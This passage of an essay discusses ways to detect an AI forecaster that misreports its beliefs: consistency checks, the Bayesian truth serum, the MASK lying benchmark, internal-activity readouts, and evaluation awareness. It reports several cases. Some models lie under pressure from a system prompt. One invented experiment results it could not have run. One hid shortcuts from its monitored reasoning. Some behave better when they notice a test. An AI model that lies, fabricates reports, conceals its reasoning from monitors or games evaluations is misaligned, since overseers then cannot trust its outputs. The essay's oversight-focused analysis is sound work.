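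Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one, because consistency shows only that someone could hold all the reported beliefs. An AI that answers every question from the same false picture of the world will not contradict itself. For example, if it falsely claims a 90 percent chance of a vote to strike and keeps its 50 percent estimate for what follows such a vote, its forecast of 45 percent is consistent, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

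*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster in a contest who thinks an election is a coin toss can pick one candidate and make every other political forecast as though that candidate had won. The forecasts then agree with one another and have an even chance of an excellent score, but they aren't what the forecaster believes. Even a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the ten checks.

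Lying consistently does expose the AI to an earlier check. It has to misreport the chance of a vote as well as the chance of a closure, and the committee can score the vote forecast sooner because the union will vote before any strike begins.

### Asking the AI to predict the other reports

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check, and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each member answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns

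ln(share of members who gave it / share that members predicted would give it)

where the predicted share is a geometric average. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the committee asks its members whether the port has at least a 25 percent chance of closing, and four of the nine say yes when everyone is honest. If they had all predicted that 25 percent of members would say yes, a yes scores ln(0.444 / 0.25), or 0.58, and a no scores ln(0.556 / 0.75), or −0.30.

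Members do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A member whose honest answer is yes expects more people to say yes than a member whose honest answer is no does. Yes therefore looks to her like the answer most likely to be more common than predicted.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, expect everyone else to be honest, and care only about the payment. Nine members isn't a large group, since one member's answer changes the share who chose it by 11 percentage points. The assumption about motives is a more serious problem, because an insurer's AI that gains from a high forecast will weigh the truth serum's payment against that gain, as it would any other payment for honesty.

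The predictions can be useful even without the payment, because the committee can check them as soon as the reports are in. Suppose the AI reports 84 and predicts that the eight humans will average 23. If it is trying to bring the group mean to its own belief, its belief must be the mean it expects, (84 + 8 × 23) / 9, or about 30. But an AI that had found the union's strike announcement and knew the humans hadn't seen it might honestly give the same two numbers. The committee therefore has to assume a motive before it can infer the AI's belief from them.

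Recent work with language models has used the idea to improve accuracy, not to catch lies. In 2017, Prelec and others proposed a related rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the vote most exceeds what the members predicted. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their model of a group of AIs, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under this rule than under majority vote. They attribute this to the rule correcting biases that human crowds share and that language models have to a lesser degree.

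Ai and colleagues also don't ask the models for predictions. They estimate the predictions from how often the models' answers to many earlier questions matched one another. This gives the models one less chance to misreport, but the researchers still assume the answers themselves are sincere.

### Statements under pressure

A committee can also check whether the AI will misstate facts it knows. Suppose the committee asks neutrally how many times strikes have closed the port in the past ten years, and the AI says two. The committee then asks for a risk summary for a customer who is considering strike insurance, and there the AI puts the number at five. The committee has caught a misstatement without waiting for an outcome or working out the AI's private probability.

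In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,500 examples on this principle. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief. They then gave it a prompt that made honesty inconvenient, such as a request for a press statement, and counted its response as a lie if it contradicted the belief. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure therefore counts as honest.

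They avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, because these might change the belief itself. A committee that tells the AI what is at stake should take the same care, because a statement like "The insurer expects many claims this year" gives the AI an incentive but is also evidence about strikes.

Among a selection of leading models in 2025, lying rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a later rerun with seven newer models. Most of those models still fit this pattern, but two were much more honest than expected.

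Some models have since scored very high. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 unpublished examples, lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96 percent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The scores are less reassuring than they look, because a model that dodges the question or has no stable belief counts as honest. According to Scale Labs, such responses make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of the total, so a model with a score of 95 might state its belief plainly only 60 to 70 percent of the time. Dodging matters less on a forecasting panel, where the AI has to submit a number.

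Progress has also not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows that Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It scored lower because it was more willing to follow a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation. When told to, it would write that the moon landing was faked. It noted in its written reasoning that such claims were false, but complied partly because it considered the request "low-harm".

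An insurer's instructions would reach its AI through the same channel. MASK can therefore help a committee choose a model that is less likely to make false statements when its owner wants them. It can't show whether a particular forecast is honest, because its prompts apply unusually strong pressure, its questions have known answers, and an AI can move a forecast from 30 to 45 without misstating any facts. The scoring also has some error, since the automated judges agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

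### Reading internal activity

The methods so far infer a belief from what the AI writes. A language model computes each word by passing long lists of numbers through many layers, and researchers can try to read the belief from those numbers instead. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns the numbers at one point in a text into a description in words. A second AI then looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the model wrote.

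In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The readouts at that point described the model as inventing an experiment. In other cases, they suggested that the model considered a warning important even though it left the warning out of its answer. Such readouts would be useful to a committee whose AI supplies evidence as well as a numerical forecast.

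A similar readout for the port question could fix a weakness in the comparison of neutral and incentivized forecasts. If the AI's reported forecast rose from 30 to 45 percent when the committee mentioned a bonus, but the readouts still indicated 30, the committee would have reason to think that the AI's belief hadn't changed. Anthropic's examples, however, concern whether the model did or noticed something, which is a much coarser distinction than 30 versus 45 percent. They also come mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged as worrying, so they don't show how often the tool would raise a false alarm on ordinary ones.

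The readouts can also be wrong, since another trained system writes them. In the browser game example, the AI's lack of any tool for running code confirmed the readout, but nothing comparable would confirm a readout of a private probability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says such tools already support the company's monitoring but aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Most committees couldn't use them anyway, because the developers of the leading models don't give customers access to the internal numbers.

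Written reasoning is easier to obtain. Many models work through a problem in words before answering, and a model might write that it is giving a higher forecast because the committee will average the forecasts. Such a remark would be strong evidence of shading, but the lack of one proves little, especially if training has discouraged such remarks.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Penalizing a forecasting AI for writing about its motives could likewise remove those motives from its written reasoning without stopping the misreports. It is better to leave the reasoning alone and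 use it only as evidence.

### When the AI recognizes a test

All these methods assume that the AI answers a test as it would answer a real request. That assumption is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects, with some justification, that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 percent also comes from staged scenarios. A plain question about a port looks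 much more like ordinary work, so an AI may recognize it as a test less often.

Fable 5.2's fall from 34 to 7 percent suggests that AIs will often behave better when they notice a test. If so, a committee should take a failed test more seriously than a passed one. An AI that changes its forecast when the stake changes has shown that it can shade, but an AI may keep its forecast the same only because it noticed the experiment.

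The committee can reduce the problem by running the test on real questions. Before each forecast, it draws lots to decide whether the AI's report will count towards the aggregate, and truthfully tells the AI the result. It then compares how far the AI's reports lie from the human average when they count and when they don't, treating a gap as positive if it favours the AI's owner.

If that gap normally varies with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 71 questions in each group would be enough to detect shading of five points, without waiting for any outcomes. The AI might put less effort into forecasts that don't count, but that should make its reports more erratic rather than tilt them towards its owner's interest. An AI whose reports lean the same way whether or not they count would still pass the test. The panel would also have to do without the AI's forecast on half of its questions.
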